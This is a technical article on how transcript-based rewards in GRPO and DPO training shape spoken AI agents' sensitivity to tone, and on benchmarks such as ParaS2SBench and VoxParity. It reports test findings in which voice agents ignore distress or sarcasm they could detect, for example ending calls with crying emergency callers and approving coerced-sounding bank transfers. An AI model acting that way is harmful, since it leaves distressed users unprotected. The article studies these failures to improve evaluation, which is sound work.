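When the replies in a group differ in wording and the best-worded one happens to sound cheerful, GRPO makes that reply's speech tokens more probable along with its text. Over many groups, these effects on the voice should roughly cancel out if tone is unrelated to the quality of the words, but not if the agent tends to sound cheerful when it gives full answers and flat when it gives poor ones. The agent would then learn to sound more cheerful in general, even though nobody judged its tone, and could do so with distressed users too.

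Chen and colleagues measured something close to this problem in end-to-end models. They compared the directions in which a preference objective pushed the model's weights through text tokens and through speech tokens. On average the two directions were almost unrelated, though this varied widely from case to case. They argue that a single score spread over many speech tokens therefore gives a mostly noisy training signal for the voice, and that this noise can build up and damage prosody.

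The third possibility is that the reward does respond to delivery, through ASR errors. Suppose the agent speaks the same 20-word reply four times, and its reward is one minus the WER. The ASR system transcribes two plain readings perfectly. It makes one mistake on a livelier reading and two on the most expressive one, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.90. These numbers are invented too. Their mean is 0.9625 and their standard deviation about 0.0415, which gives

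$$\hat A \approx +0.90,\quad +0.90,\quad -0.30,\quad -1.51$$

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the size of the original differences hardly matters. A difference of two words in twenty is therefore enough to push the model strongly away from the most expressive reading. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would give the same advantages.

This amplification is greatest when the replies are otherwise equal. If a text judge's content scores vary widely within a group, they dominate the standard deviation and the recognition errors have little effect. But the variant that Tyagi and colleagues used for SteerDuplex normalises the rewards separately before adding them, so a small recognition term would keep its full weight in every group.

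A reward based on text that the agent wrote ignores delivery, so a developer can simply add a separate reward for the voice. A reward based on an ASR transcript can penalise delivery, so an added voice reward may first have to overcome a push towards the speech that the ASR system transcribes most accurately. That push is useful against mumbling but harmful when speech is hard to transcribe merely because it is excited or tearful. Giving the full transcript reward to every reply below some WER would limit the harm. With a threshold of 10%, the four readings above would all receive the same reward.

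DPO can have the same bias. To improve intelligibility, Arora and colleagues had their system speak each text reply ten times and paired recordings of the same reply. The preferred recording had the lowest WER, and the rejected one had to be worse by a set margin. Because the wording is identical within each pair, training can only change delivery, even though the score counts only word errors. WER fell from 6.1% to 3.3%. The margin removes pairs with similar WERs, but it wouldn't correct for an ASR system that consistently does worse on expressive speech. Their main results include no expressiveness score for a model trained on these pairs alone, so they don't show whether training made the speech less expressive.

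### Whether the policy and the reward receive the tone

The mall example has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the policy and the judge have access to the user's tone. The table assumes that half the users are angry and that training reaches the reply with the highest reward, with no drift penalty. The last column is based on the users' real moods, which may differ from the judge's guess.

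| Policy receives the tone | Judge receives the tone | What the reward favours | Average score for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | One reply for everyone, chosen by the judge's guess | 3.5 if neutral, otherwise 3 |
| No | Yes | The neutral question for everyone | 3.5 |
| Yes | No | One reply for everyone, chosen by the judge's guess | 3.5 if neutral, otherwise 3 |
| Yes | Yes | A different reply for each mood | 5 |

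A plain cascade with a text judge belongs in the top row. An end-to-end model can also belong there if its developers replace the users' recordings with synthetic speech, as Wu and colleagues did with Moshi.

Switching to a judge that hears the audio, and changing nothing else, does little for a plain cascade. Suppose the language model produces one congratulation, one commiseration and two neutral questions for the same transcript. If the recording was happy, the advantages are +1.22 for congratulation, −1.57 for commiseration and +0.17 for each neutral question. If it was angry, the first two values swap. Over equal numbers of happy and angry recordings, congratulation and commiseration each average −0.17, while each neutral question stays at +0.17. This is an improvement, because the reward now reflects how often users are actually happy or angry instead of a guess. But the language model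 receives the same text in both cases, so it must give both groups the same mix of replies, whatever the reward.

An end-to-end model trained with a text judge has access to tone of voice but gets no reward for using it. Billa's experiments suggest that models can leave such information unused. He could still recover pitch and loudness from the last-layer activations of two speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, although pitch less well than at the start. When he removed the directions that encoded them, Ultravox's accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and by 4.0 at detecting sarcasm.

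The result was less clear for Qwen2-Audio, which lost 18 points on emotion. Removing a larger set of random directions hurt both models' emotion recognition even more, and Billa advises caution about those figures. Pitch and loudness are also only part of what a voice conveys. Billa concludes that training objectives, not architectures, are the bottleneck. That fits the invariance argument, but his study didn't retrain either model with a different objective, so it doesn't test the claim directly.

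Even when both the policy and the judge receive the tone, the agent has to produce a good reply by chance before GRPO can reinforce it. If it commiserates with angry speakers in 1% of its replies, a group of eight replies has about an 8% chance of including a commiseration. At 20%, the chance is about 83%. Yang and colleagues observed this problem in existing models, which tended to give similar replies whatever the user's tone and so received uniformly low scores. They first trained their model on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added nothing after five hours of demonstrations, but usually helped after ten or more. They attribute the failure to the reward model, which had too few good replies to learn from.

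### Giving a cascade style labels

A developer can move a cascade out of the top half of the table by describing the user's voice in text. A classifier uses the recording to add a label such as "angry" to the transcript, so the language model gets different inputs for the two versions of the mall sentence. Yang and colleagues' labelled cascade did far better than their plain one, but it was given the correct labels, whereas a deployed system has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes.

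The mall scores show how good the classifier must be. If it names the right mood with probability $a$, and happy and angry speakers are equally common, an agent that always follows the label scores

$$5a+(1-a)=1+4a$$

on average. This exceeds the neutral question's 3.5 only if $a$ is above 0.625. At 80% accuracy the agent scores 4.2. A label that includes the classifier's confidence is better still, because the language model can ask a neutral question when the classifier is unsure.

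The judge needs the label too. If only the language model receives it, the reward still has one best reply per transcript, and training may teach the model to disregard the label. But if both receive the same classifier's output, they share its mistakes. With a classifier that is 80% accurate, the judge would give a perfect 5 to an agent that followed every label, while the same agent would score 4.2 if judged against users' real moods. Developers can avoid this during training by giving the judge labels from people or from the known style of a scripted recording.

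An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues found smaller benefits. Their model, ParalinGPT, was built on a text model with 345 million parameters. It could also use sentiment labels for earlier turns and embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the sound of each turn. On recorded telephone conversations, a text-only model given the earlier turns scored 14.5 in BLEU against the other person's actual reply. The version with embeddings and labels scored 14.9. The experiment used correct transcripts and past labels, so errors in a real system would probably have reduced the gain. BLEU is also a harsh test for conversation, where many different replies would be acceptable.

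The order in which ParalinGPT generated its outputs made a larger difference. It did best when it predicted the user's sentiment first, then the sentiment of its reply, then the reply itself. When it generated the reply before the reply's sentiment, BLEU fell from 14.5 to 13.1. Labels are therefore better placed where the language model processes them before it starts to answer.

Labels only partly solve the problem because they keep just what their designer thought to include. The label "angry" doesn't show which word the user stressed or whether they were slightly annoyed or close to shouting. A free-text description can hold more, but it is still another model's summary, and the language model can't go back to the recording. The embeddings in ParalinGPT avoid that limit, but a system that passes them to its language model is no longer a plain cascade.

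### End-to-end models that also write text

When an end-to-end model writes its reply as well as speaking it, developers can train the text and the speech on different preferences. Arora and colleagues' system transcribes the user's turn and writes its reply before speaking. A text judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rated ten candidate texts for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation, and DPO used the resulting preferences to adjust only the probability of the text. For preferences about sound, both replies in a pair had the same text, and DPO adjusted the probability of the speech given that text. They also tried applying the text judge's preferences to speech, but training on text alone gave the strongest and most stable gains. The share of replies that a smaller Qwen2.5 model rated below 5 out of 10 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%.

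This division stops speech tokens from getting undeserved credit for good words, but it doesn't teach the model to respond to the user's tone. The model could choose words that suit an angry voice, but the text judge doesn't reward it for doing so.

A loss on text tokens can still change how the agent sounds, most simply by changing its words, because the model generates speech to match its text. If training makes "I'm so sorry" more common, the agent may sound softer more often even if it speaks each phrase exactly as before.

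The other route is through shared weights. When a text-only update changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the probability of a speech token changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^S_j\mid c^S_j)\approx\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^S_j\mid c^S_j)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is zero if the update is at right angles to the direction that would make the speech token more probable. Chen and colleagues measured a typical angle close to 90 degrees, but with enough variation that individual updates can change the voice either way.

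Their results on VITA-Audio, a model that alternates between text and speech tokens, show that an average can hide such changes. Text-only DPO barely changed the model's average expressiveness score, from 2.55 to 2.56, but its empathy score rose from 4.01 to 4.38 and its score for controlling acoustic features such as speed fell from 2.26 to 2.03. DPO on all tokens lowered the average to 1.22. With GRPO the gap was smaller, with averages of 2.56 for text tokens only and 2.43 for all tokens.

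These comparisons concern which tokens to train. They don't show what a transcript-based reward would have done to the same models, because the judge in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs received the spoken reply. Training all the tokens also didn't always do harm. The score of Kimi-Audio, which produces text and speech in parallel, rose from 2.56 to 2.65 with GRPO on every token.

The architecture affects how far a text update can spread. In a Thinker–Talker model, developers can train the Thinker's text and leave the Talker's weights alone. The Talker keeps the same skills but receives different input. In a model with a single shared network, a text update can also change the weights that produce speech. If a model writes no text at all, like the one Lin and colleagues trained in Align-SLM, developers have to apply a score for words to the speech tokens.

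### The case for cascades

A cascade cannot learn to use tone of voice, whereas an end-to-end model could but isn't rewarded for it. There are still good reasons to choose a cascade. Safety training and other alignment work done on text carry over to it, apart from problems caused by ASR errors. Adding speech to a language model, as end-to-end systems do, can weaken what it learned from text. When Chen and colleagues trained VITA-Audio to imitate replies to spoken instructions, its average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 55.0 to 50.7.

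For tasks where words are enough, an end-to-end model may behave much like a cascade. Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade built from the Whisper ASR model and the same language model that Ultravox contains. When they classified news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. The cascades coped better with background noise. With babble as loud as the speaker, the stronger cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across the tasks where words are enough, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions.

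Billa also says cascades have lower latency, while Wu and colleagues cite accumulated delay as a reason to abandon them. The models in Billa's comparison answered in text, so it didn't include the delay from text-to-speech. Wu and colleagues add that cascades are designed for clear turn-taking, so they handle interruptions and silences badly. For an agent that has to talk in real time, these problems may outweigh the convenience of aligning it as text.

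Cascades are easier to debug than end-to-end systems. Suppose a labelled cascade congratulates an angry user on the new mall. The developer can check the emotion label. If it was "happy", the classifier was wrong, and if it was "angry", the language model failed to use it. If the text was sympathetic but the voice was cheerful, the fault lies in the TTS program or the style instructions it received. Developers can then test and reward each part separately.

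An end-to-end model's written text contains its reply but usually not its estimate of the user's mood. One way to make that estimate visible is to have the model name the user's sentiment before replying, as ParalinGPT does. A developer could train an end-to-end agent to do the same and score the label against the recording's known tone. This would reward the agent for recognizing tone even if a text judge scored the rest of the reply.

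## Testing whether the agent notices sarcasm, distress and hesitation

An agent may keep a sensitivity to tone that it learned before reward training, so a developer has to test the agent itself. The most direct test is to play it both recordings in a contrastive pair and check whether each reply suits the speaker's delivery.

### Writing and recording the pairs

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, ParaS2SBench, this way. A language model wrote everyday remarks and requests, each with two contrasting deliveries. It then checked them for three properties:

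- **Relevance.** The delivery has to change the best reply. The language model wrote a reply for each delivery, and the sentence was out if the two replies were similar.
- **Plausibility.** Both deliveries have to make sense. A request for cervical cancer screening, for example, sounds odd in a man's voice.
- **Neutrality.** The words alone shouldn't suggest one delivery over the other. "I just got a call from my boss" passes this check.

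A language model may wrongly judge a sentence neutral, so researchers should check how much the words alone reveal about the speaker's tone. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, gave a text model three written sentences and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Out of 20 attempts each, it answered yes 0 times for distress, 0 for fear and 5 for sarcasm, so the wording of the sarcastic sentence was a slight clue.

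Yang and colleagues produced most of the recordings with TTS. They discarded any that an ASR system transcribed badly, and any emotional ones that scored too low on an emotion classifier. Three people then listened to the rest and kept only those with the right words and delivery. This left 300 sentences each for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, with two recordings of every sentence. The automatic filters probably made the test easier than real conversation, because they favour clear speech and obvious emotion.

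Human checks matter because automatic ones can be badly wrong. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) used a judge model to approve most of the recordings for VoxParity, a benchmark of simulated phone calls. On 61 recordings that people had also rated, the judge agreed with them only a third of the time.

Listeners should hear both recordings in a pair without knowing the intended delivery, since the neutral one may also not sound as intended. In a study by Bartelds and colleagues, five listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgments of the emotional recordings, but also in 4 of 15 judgments of the neutral ones.

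Human listeners' answers show how obvious a cue is. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, asked a TTS program for a "strongly frustrated" voice. Ten listeners labelled only 56% of the resulting excerpts as frustrated, along with 25% of the neutral ones. Missing a cue this faint is a less serious fault than missing sobbing, so test results should include how well people did on the same recordings.

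### Scoring both replies together

ParaS2SBench scores each reply from 1 to 5 for how naturally it follows what the user said and how they said it. A reply gets 5 if its words and voice both suit the user, and 4 if the words are right but the voice adds nothing. A flat reply to a sad question gets 2, and a reply that thanks the user for a sarcastic compliment gets 1.

An agent that thanks both the sincere and the sarcastic speaker gets 5 for the first reply and 1 for the second, which averages 3. Yang and colleagues found this pattern often. An average near 3 out of 5 may seem moderately successful, but it is a warning sign that the agent may be ignoring tone of voice.

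The average can't distinguish this agent from one that gives a bland reply worth 3 each time. Keeping the two scores together does, and a developer can count a pair as passed only if both replies score at least 4. Another useful check is to score each reply against the other recording as well. Let $s(y,x)$ be the score of reply $y$ to recording $x$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the agent's replies to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Then

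$$D=\frac{s(y_1,x_1)+s(y_2,x_2)}{2}-\frac{s(y_1,x_2)+s(y_2,x_1)}{2}$$

is the average score of the replies in their proper places, minus their average score when swapped. If the agent's choice of reply doesn't depend on the delivery, $D$ averages zero over many pairs, even if its replies vary at random.

| Agent's replies to a sincere and a sarcastic compliment | Scores | Average | Passes the pair? | $D$ |
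|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks both speakers | 5 and 1 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Gives both the same bland reply | 3 and 3 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Thanks the sincere speaker and apologises to the sarcastic one | 5 and 5 | 5 | Yes | 4 |

VoxParity shows how much scoring by pair changes the results. In each scenario the agent must choose an action, such as taking a payment or sending help, and code checks the choice without a judge model. On calls where the sound should affect the decision, a cascade that used only the transcript still scored 0.34 out of 1. But across 130 scenarios whose correct action differed between deliveries, it got both versions right only 5% of the time, and it did so only because the ASR transcripts differed. The best of 28 audio models got both right 35% of the time.

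Mangla also ran each system that accepts text on the exact transcript of every call. If $a$ is a system's score on audio and $t$ its score on the transcript, the benefit from the sound is

$$(a_{\text{system}}-t_{\text{system}})-(a_{\text{cascade}}-t_{\text{cascade}})$$

Subtracting the cascade's change removes the effect of transcription errors. By this measure, 11 of the 23 systems that could take the test made significant use of the audio, but only one of seven production real-time agents did.

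When the agent fails a pair, it may have missed the cue, or it may have detected the cue and still replied badly. To find out which, the developer can play the recording again in a new session and ask the agent how the speaker sounds.

### How existing models score on ParaS2SBench

ParaS2SBench also includes 1,490 human recordings from IEMOCAP, a collection of dialogues performed by actors, and MELD, which uses scenes from *Friends*. Each recording has only one delivery, so the recordings can't form pairs. Yang and colleagues checked that the delivery was relevant to the reply, but they didn't require neutral wording. They also removed turns of fewer than five words.

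The scores below are averages from an automatic judge that received the user's true style label. The overall score is the mean of the scores for the four synthetic categories and the two sets of human recordings.

| System | Sarcasm | Emotion (synthetic) | All synthetic pairs | Human recordings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-GPT-TTS, a cascade that ignores tone | 3.01 | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
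| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.94 | 3.65 | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| gpt-4o-audio-preview | 2.96 | 3.63 | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Gemini | 3.26 | 3.81 | 3.45 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Cascade given the true labels | 4.79 | 4.69 | 4.71 | 4.77 | 4.73 |

The cascade that ignores tone averages almost exactly 3 on the synthetic pairs. It scores higher on human recordings, probably because their wording is less neutral and a system can infer some of the emotion from the transcript. The overall score therefore makes a system that ignores tone look slightly better than the synthetic pairs alone do.

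Yang and colleagues conclude that most existing models do about as well as this cascade. The sarcasm scores fit that conclusion, but the three audio models score 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than the cascade on emotion. They may be detecting some emotional cues, or they may sound warmer with everyone. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but swapping the replies would.

Human raters gave similar results. Ten people who had not seen the scoring guide rated a sample of replies, giving the plain cascade an overall average of 3.23, ChatGPT's voice mode 3.56 and the cascade with true labels 4.92. On sarcasm, voice mode scored 3.08 and the plain cascade 3.11. The raters were generally more lenient than the project's expert annotators. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may mind tone-deaf replies less than the benchmark implies.

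The scores show that these models are largely insensitive to tone of voice. They don't show that transcript-based rewards are the cause, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare models trained with different rewards. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, because existing spoken dialogue datasets rarely show how a reply should change with the user's delivery.

Their own results with the open model Kimi-Audio support this explanation. The model scored 2.35 overall, and training it on demonstrations with varied deliveries raised this to 3.96 before any reinforcement learning. Some of the gain probably came from fixing other problems, since the original model scored only 1.27 on human recordings, much worse than the cascade that ignored tone.

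Unsuitable data and a reward that ignores tone could both contribute to an agent's failure to notice sarcasm, distress or hesitation. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same recordings, one with a transcript-based reward and one with a reward that accounts for delivery. Running the same contrastive pairs before and after training would show what each reward changed. The test should use different topics and voices from the training data, as Yang and colleagues' test does.

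### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is the hardest cue to detect from words alone because it can reverse their meaning. Yang and colleagues asked for sarcastic sentences with cheerful, supportive wording and banned giveaways such as "yeah right" and exaggerated punctuation. Most of the existing models they tested scored below 3 on the sarcasm pairs.

Models released in 2026 have made similar mistakes. Bartelds and colleagues tested four production systems that converse in real time: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash. In one scenario, the system phones a past supporter of a community center to recruit volunteers for a food drive. The person answers "Wow, what a fantastic opportunity" and asks to sign up, in either a sincere or a mocking voice. All four systems enrolled the sarcastic speaker in all five runs, and none commented on the sarcasm, even though they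 had been instructed to listen for whether the person's agreement matched their actual willingness.

When asked directly whether the speaker sounded sarcastic, three of the four systems could usually tell the recordings apart. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the sincere recording sarcastic in all 20 attempts and the sarcastic one sarcastic in only 4. Explicitly telling the systems not to enroll someone whose tone seemed insincere barely helped. Gemini declined to enroll the sarcastic speaker in one of five runs, and the other systems either enrolled the speaker or put off the decision.

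Mangla also found that systems can recognise sarcasm and still fail to act on it. In one retail call, the system offers a warranty and the customer replies, "Oh absolutely, add that on." If the customer is being sarcastic, the system should record that they declined. Thirteen of 27 systems identified the sarcasm when asked, but all 13 started the warranty sign-up anyway. VoxParity has only eight sarcasm scenarios, which is too few to give a precise failure rate.

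Synthetic sarcasm also needs careful checking. Mangla recorded some sarcastic lines himself because TTS programs perform them poorly. If a synthetic line doesn't sound sarcastic to people, the agent's literal interpretation shouldn't count as an error.

### Distress

Some distress tests use neutral words, and others use words that deny the distress. "I just got a call from my boss" doesn't reveal the speaker's mood, so the agent only has to notice the distress in the voice. "Everything's fine" in a tearful voice is harder, because the agent has to give the voice more weight than the words.

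In one scenario from Bartelds and colleagues, the system plays a 911 dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller says, "It was an accident — everything's fine." All four systems ended the call in all five runs when the caller was crying, just as they did when the caller was calm. The correct response to the crying caller was to arrange a safety check.

In another scenario, a bank customer authorises an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice, which can be a sign of coercion. The systems approved the transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

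Five runs are too few to tell us much about any one system. A system that ended the call only 55% of the time would still end it in all five runs about one time in 20. The agreement across four systems is more convincing, although every run of a scenario used the same synthetic opening line for each delivery.

Three of the four systems could usually identify the distress and the fear when asked directly. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, was unreliable. It called the calm emergency caller distressed in 15 of 20 attempts and the calm bank customer frightened in all 20.

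Extra instructions helped in the transfer scenario but not in the emergency scenario. When told not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems escalated the frightened customer's request in two to five out of five runs. They still approved the calm customer's transfer in four out of five. A similar instruction in the emergency scenario made the systems mention the caller's distress more often, but they kept the line open in only one run.

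When given a milder instruction to pay attention to how the customer sounded, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five transfers for the frightened customer and three of five for the calm one. The system had become more cautious with both, which would have looked like an improvement in a test with only frightened customers.

Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026 on a wider range of calls. When the sound of a call required a protective action, the systems carried out the routine request instead 41% of the time. They took an unnecessary protective action on 12% of ordinary calls. The plain cascade's figures were 58% and 15%. Access to the sound therefore reduced both kinds of error, but not nearly enough.

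When the four leading systems had identified the caller's state, they still acted on the words rather than the tone in 6% of cases involving acute alarm, such as panic, gasping or grief, and in 52% of cases involving quieter states, such as confusion, resignation, sarcasm or tears over a debt. In one call, a panicked person reports water everywhere, and all four systems sent an emergency response. In another, a sobbing person offers $40 towards a debt and says it is all they have. All four identified the sobbing, but three took the payment instead of starting a hardship review.

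Mangla chose these groups after seeing the data, and some of the correct actions are debatable, as he acknowledges for the debt call. Nearly all the recordings used the same synthetic voice. But the contrast is large enough that a distress test should cover quiet resignation as well as crying and panic.

Detection also failed on some urgent calls. In one, a caller gasps for breath while asking for an inhaler refill. None of the four leading systems identified the breathlessness, and 25 of the 28 processed the refill. No system chose the medical escalation that the scenario called for.

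More often, the leading systems detected a cue and then chose the wrong action. Mangla estimates that perfect detection would raise their scores by only 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28. They scored 0.33 higher than a words-only system in scenarios that told the system what to do about the caller's emotional state, but had no detectable advantage in scenarios without such a rule. When Mangla added the missing rules, the two models he tested chose correctly 17 percentage points more often. A developer should therefore test the agent with its actual operating instructions, because they may determine whether it acts on distress at all.

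#### Milder signs of distress

Detection can fail almost completely when the voice is only mildly upset. Luo and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. When the wording was neutral, each model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of recordings. Seven of the eight, however, detected strong acted anger in 73% to 100% of recordings.

Two of the models were open, so Luo and colleagues could examine their internal representations. From the output of the models' audio encoders, a simple classifier could pick the frustrated recording out of a pair with 67% accuracy for one model and 69% for the other, where guessing gives 50%. When the models began to answer, its accuracy was down to 61% and 54%, respectively. Some information about the voice had therefore entered the models, but some of it had been lost by the time they began to answer.

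Luo and colleagues' tasks included mathematics and science questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the speaker's tone. Seven models answered about as accurately when the voice was frustrated as when it was neutral. Luo and colleagues point out that this similar accuracy isn't robustness if a model never registered the frustration. The result also doesn't show how the models would reply to a frustrated user in conversation. Testing that requires sentences whose best reply depends on the tone.

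Studies of human recordings provide some evidence that distress can be audible in a speaker's voice when it isn't apparent from the words. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examined calls between patients and a clinical voice agent. In one, a patient says "No, no" in a sharp, clipped voice. Two models labelled the turn calm from the words but frustrated from the voice. The evaluation set had only six turns like this. Tone may matter most in such short replies, but ParaS2SBench's five-word minimum would have excluded this one from its human recordings.

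*CBT-Audio* (2026) asked models to estimate patients' distress from recordings of therapy sessions. In four case studies where a patient's voice and words suggested different levels of distress, adding the audio brought the estimate closer to the reference.

The benefit of audio varies widely between datasets. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), audio corrected a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the relevant MELD recordings, but in only about 3% of those from eNTERFACE, another collection of emotional speech. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that several models were often less accurate at naming the emotion in neutrally worded speech when they had a transcript as well as the audio.

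These four studies tested whether models could recognise or estimate emotion, not whether agents replied well. The systems in Bartelds and colleagues' study often ignored distress that they could identify, so good recognition scores can't replace a test of replies.

### Hesitation

A transcript can preserve an "um", a repeated word or a restart, but a plain transcript doesn't mark pauses or drawn-out words. How much hesitation reaches a text model or a text judge therefore depends on what the ASR system transcribes.

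Mangla's cascade used Whisper to transcribe 150 calls in which the cue was the caller's delivery, disfluency or identity, and no added filler or repetition appeared in any of the transcripts. This doesn't measure how often Whisper drops fillers, because only 14 of the recordings depended on disfluency or silence, and the rest tested other cues, mainly emotion. It also doesn't establish a general rate for fillers, pauses or restarts, because the test used one ASR model and almost entirely one synthetic voice.

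To measure how often a particular ASR system keeps signs of hesitation, a developer can have people transcribe a sample of real calls word for word, marking every filler, restart and long pause. The developer can then count how many of each appear in the ASR output.

The usual word error rate (WER) can hide the losses. Suppose a user says "I, um, I think so" and the ASR system writes "I think so". The transcript's WER is 0.4 against the exact words, because two of the five are deleted, but zero against a tidied reference that also reads "I think so". A very low WER may therefore mean that the ASR system removes the same hesitations as the people who prepared the reference transcripts.

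Keeping fillers in the transcript may not be enough to change what an agent does. Mangla replaced Whisper with an ASR system that preserves them, and the cascade still made no detectable use of sound in its decisions. Adding tags for emotion and background sounds helped slightly. Few of the calls depended on hesitation, so the result is only weak evidence about how a language model responds to "um".

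There is little evidence on how agents reply to hesitant users. ParaS2SBench has no hesitation category. VoxParity has 12 scenarios involving disfluency or silence, but some are about lost information, such as a line that drops while the caller is giving an address. Mangla's main analysis groups these scenarios with cues such as background noise and second voices. The closest example is a confused bank customer who asks what happens next with a claim. Eight systems identified the confusion, but all of them gave a routine status update instead of referring the customer for extra support. However, confusion isn't the same as hesitation, and Mangla notes that a reader might dispute the correct action here.

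A hesitation test needs to separate the two ways in which the cue can reach an agent. Suppose an agent asks whether to book a non-refundable ticket and the user says "Yes, book it." A prompt, confident answer calls for a booking, and a slow, uncertain one calls for a quick check first. The uncertain version should come in two forms:

- The first keeps exactly the same words and uses only pauses and intonation. A cascade with plain transcripts should fail this pair.
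- The second adds an "um" or a restart. A cascade can pass if its ASR system keeps the extra words and its language model takes them into account.

If an agent passes only the second pair, it is probably responding to the extra words and not to the sound of the voice. The test also needs users who say "um" out of habit but are sure of what they want, since an agent that double-checks every "um" would soon become annoying.

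### Tests that score only the text of a reply

Three earlier benchmarks, StyleTalk, SD-Eval and VoxDialogue, also test whether a reply suits the way the user spoke, but they evaluate the reply as text. StyleTalk is the closest to ParaS2SBench, because Yang and colleagues took the idea of contrasting deliveries from it. In StyleTalk, the model must also choose a speaking style for its reply by writing a label from a short list of styles that a particular TTS product supports, so StyleTalk can't evaluate a model that produces speech directly.

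SD-Eval and VoxDialogue differ mainly in their input. According to *WavBench* (2026), SD-Eval uses real recordings, which don't always match the situations an agent would face, while VoxDialogue builds speech to fit dialogue scenarios and covers a wider range of vocal cues. *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both benchmarks compare the text of replies, using measures such as BLEU and judgments from ChatGPT.

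Text-based scoring can still detect whether an agent noticed the user's tone, as long as the judge is given the user's actual tone or a separate reference reply for each tone. For example, if the agent thanks a sarcastic user, the mistake is visible in the transcript. On ParaS2SBench's scale, text is often enough to distinguish a 1 from a 4.

It usually can't distinguish a 4 from a 5, because that difference lies in the agent's voice.

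## Checking how the reply is spoken

A text judge can't detect a mismatch between an agent's words and its delivery. The voice can contradict the words, as when a user says their father has died and the agent answers "I'm so sorry for your loss" in a cheerful voice. It can also be so flat that a kind sentence sounds like a recorded announcement.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, describe flat prosody and misplaced emotion in end-to-end models that understand conversations well. They argue that these models produce speech from internal representations trained mainly to predict text. Such representations may lack information needed for speech, such as which word to stress. The cause is simpler in a plain cascade, where the TTS program receives the words "So it's on Friday" but no indication of whether the user has mentioned a wedding or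 a funeral.

### What listeners do when words and tone conflict

Tone changes how people interpret a message even when the words are clear. In one experiment, people heard news stories, film descriptions and health stories in recorded and synthetic voices. A happy voice made the content seem happier. Listeners liked the content more when the voice's emotion matched it, but found it more credible when the emotion didn't match. A developer who asks listeners only whether they trust an agent could therefore miss a mismatch between voice and content.

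Not every study finds an effect. Boye (2007), in *Developing Voices for Smart Homes*, asked 40 people to rate how suitable spoken messages were, and the effect of the voice's emotion didn't depend on what the message was about. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether listeners give more weight to tone or to words. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing*, suggest that language and culture may explain the conflicting results, since much of the evidence that words dominate comes from Western countries. Their 30 Mandarin-speaking participants responded faster and more strongly to emotion in the tone than to emotion in the meaning. But each word in the experiment conveyed emotion through only one of the two, so tone and meaning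 never conflicted.

Listeners may respond differently to tone when a voice is synthetic. *Differences in Gradient Emotion Perception* (Cohn, Raveh and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which happy words in a sad voice sounded happier to listeners when the voice was synthetic than when it was human, apparently because listeners relied less on the synthetic voice's tone. In their own experiment, Cohn and colleagues applied the same "happiness" adjustments to neutral sentences spoken by a human voice and Amazon's Alexa voice. As the adjustment increased, the 99 listeners heard more excitement in both voices, but only the human voice sounded more positive. The changes were small, at most about six points on a 100-point scale.

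TTS has improved since then, but listeners still misidentify the emotion it is meant to convey fairly often. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, 38 participants identified the intended emotion in 79.82% of human recordings and 72.65% of recordings from an advanced TTS system. Setting a voice to "sad" doesn't guarantee that people will hear sadness, so developers need to test the voice itself, in the language their users speak.

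### Comparing recordings of the same words

If training changes both the wording and the voice of a reply, a listener who prefers the old version may be reacting to either. The developer should therefore have the agent speak the same set of replies, word for word, before and after training. In a cascade, the developer can send the same text to the TTS program. With an end-to-end model that writes text, the developer can supply the text tokens and let the model generate only the speech. Several recordings of each reply are better than one, because the delivery varies from sample to sample.

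The developer can also use fixed wording to test whether the agent adapts its voice to the conversation. The agent says "So it's on Friday" once after a user mentions a wedding and once after a user mentions a funeral. Listeners then rate how well each recording suits its own conversation and the other one. If they find the swapped recordings just as suitable, the agent isn't adapting its delivery. The developer can calculate the score $D$ as in the tests of sarcasm and distress, using recordings in place of replies.

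*PromptTTSD* (2026) provides a suitable five-point scale. Its listeners received the dialogue so far and one recording, and judged whether the emotion, prosody, energy, pace and manner fitted the context. A 1 means the delivery strongly conflicts with the context, and a 3 means it is plausible but has noticeable mismatches or too little expression. A condolence spoken cheerfully should get a 1, and one spoken flatly perhaps a 3.

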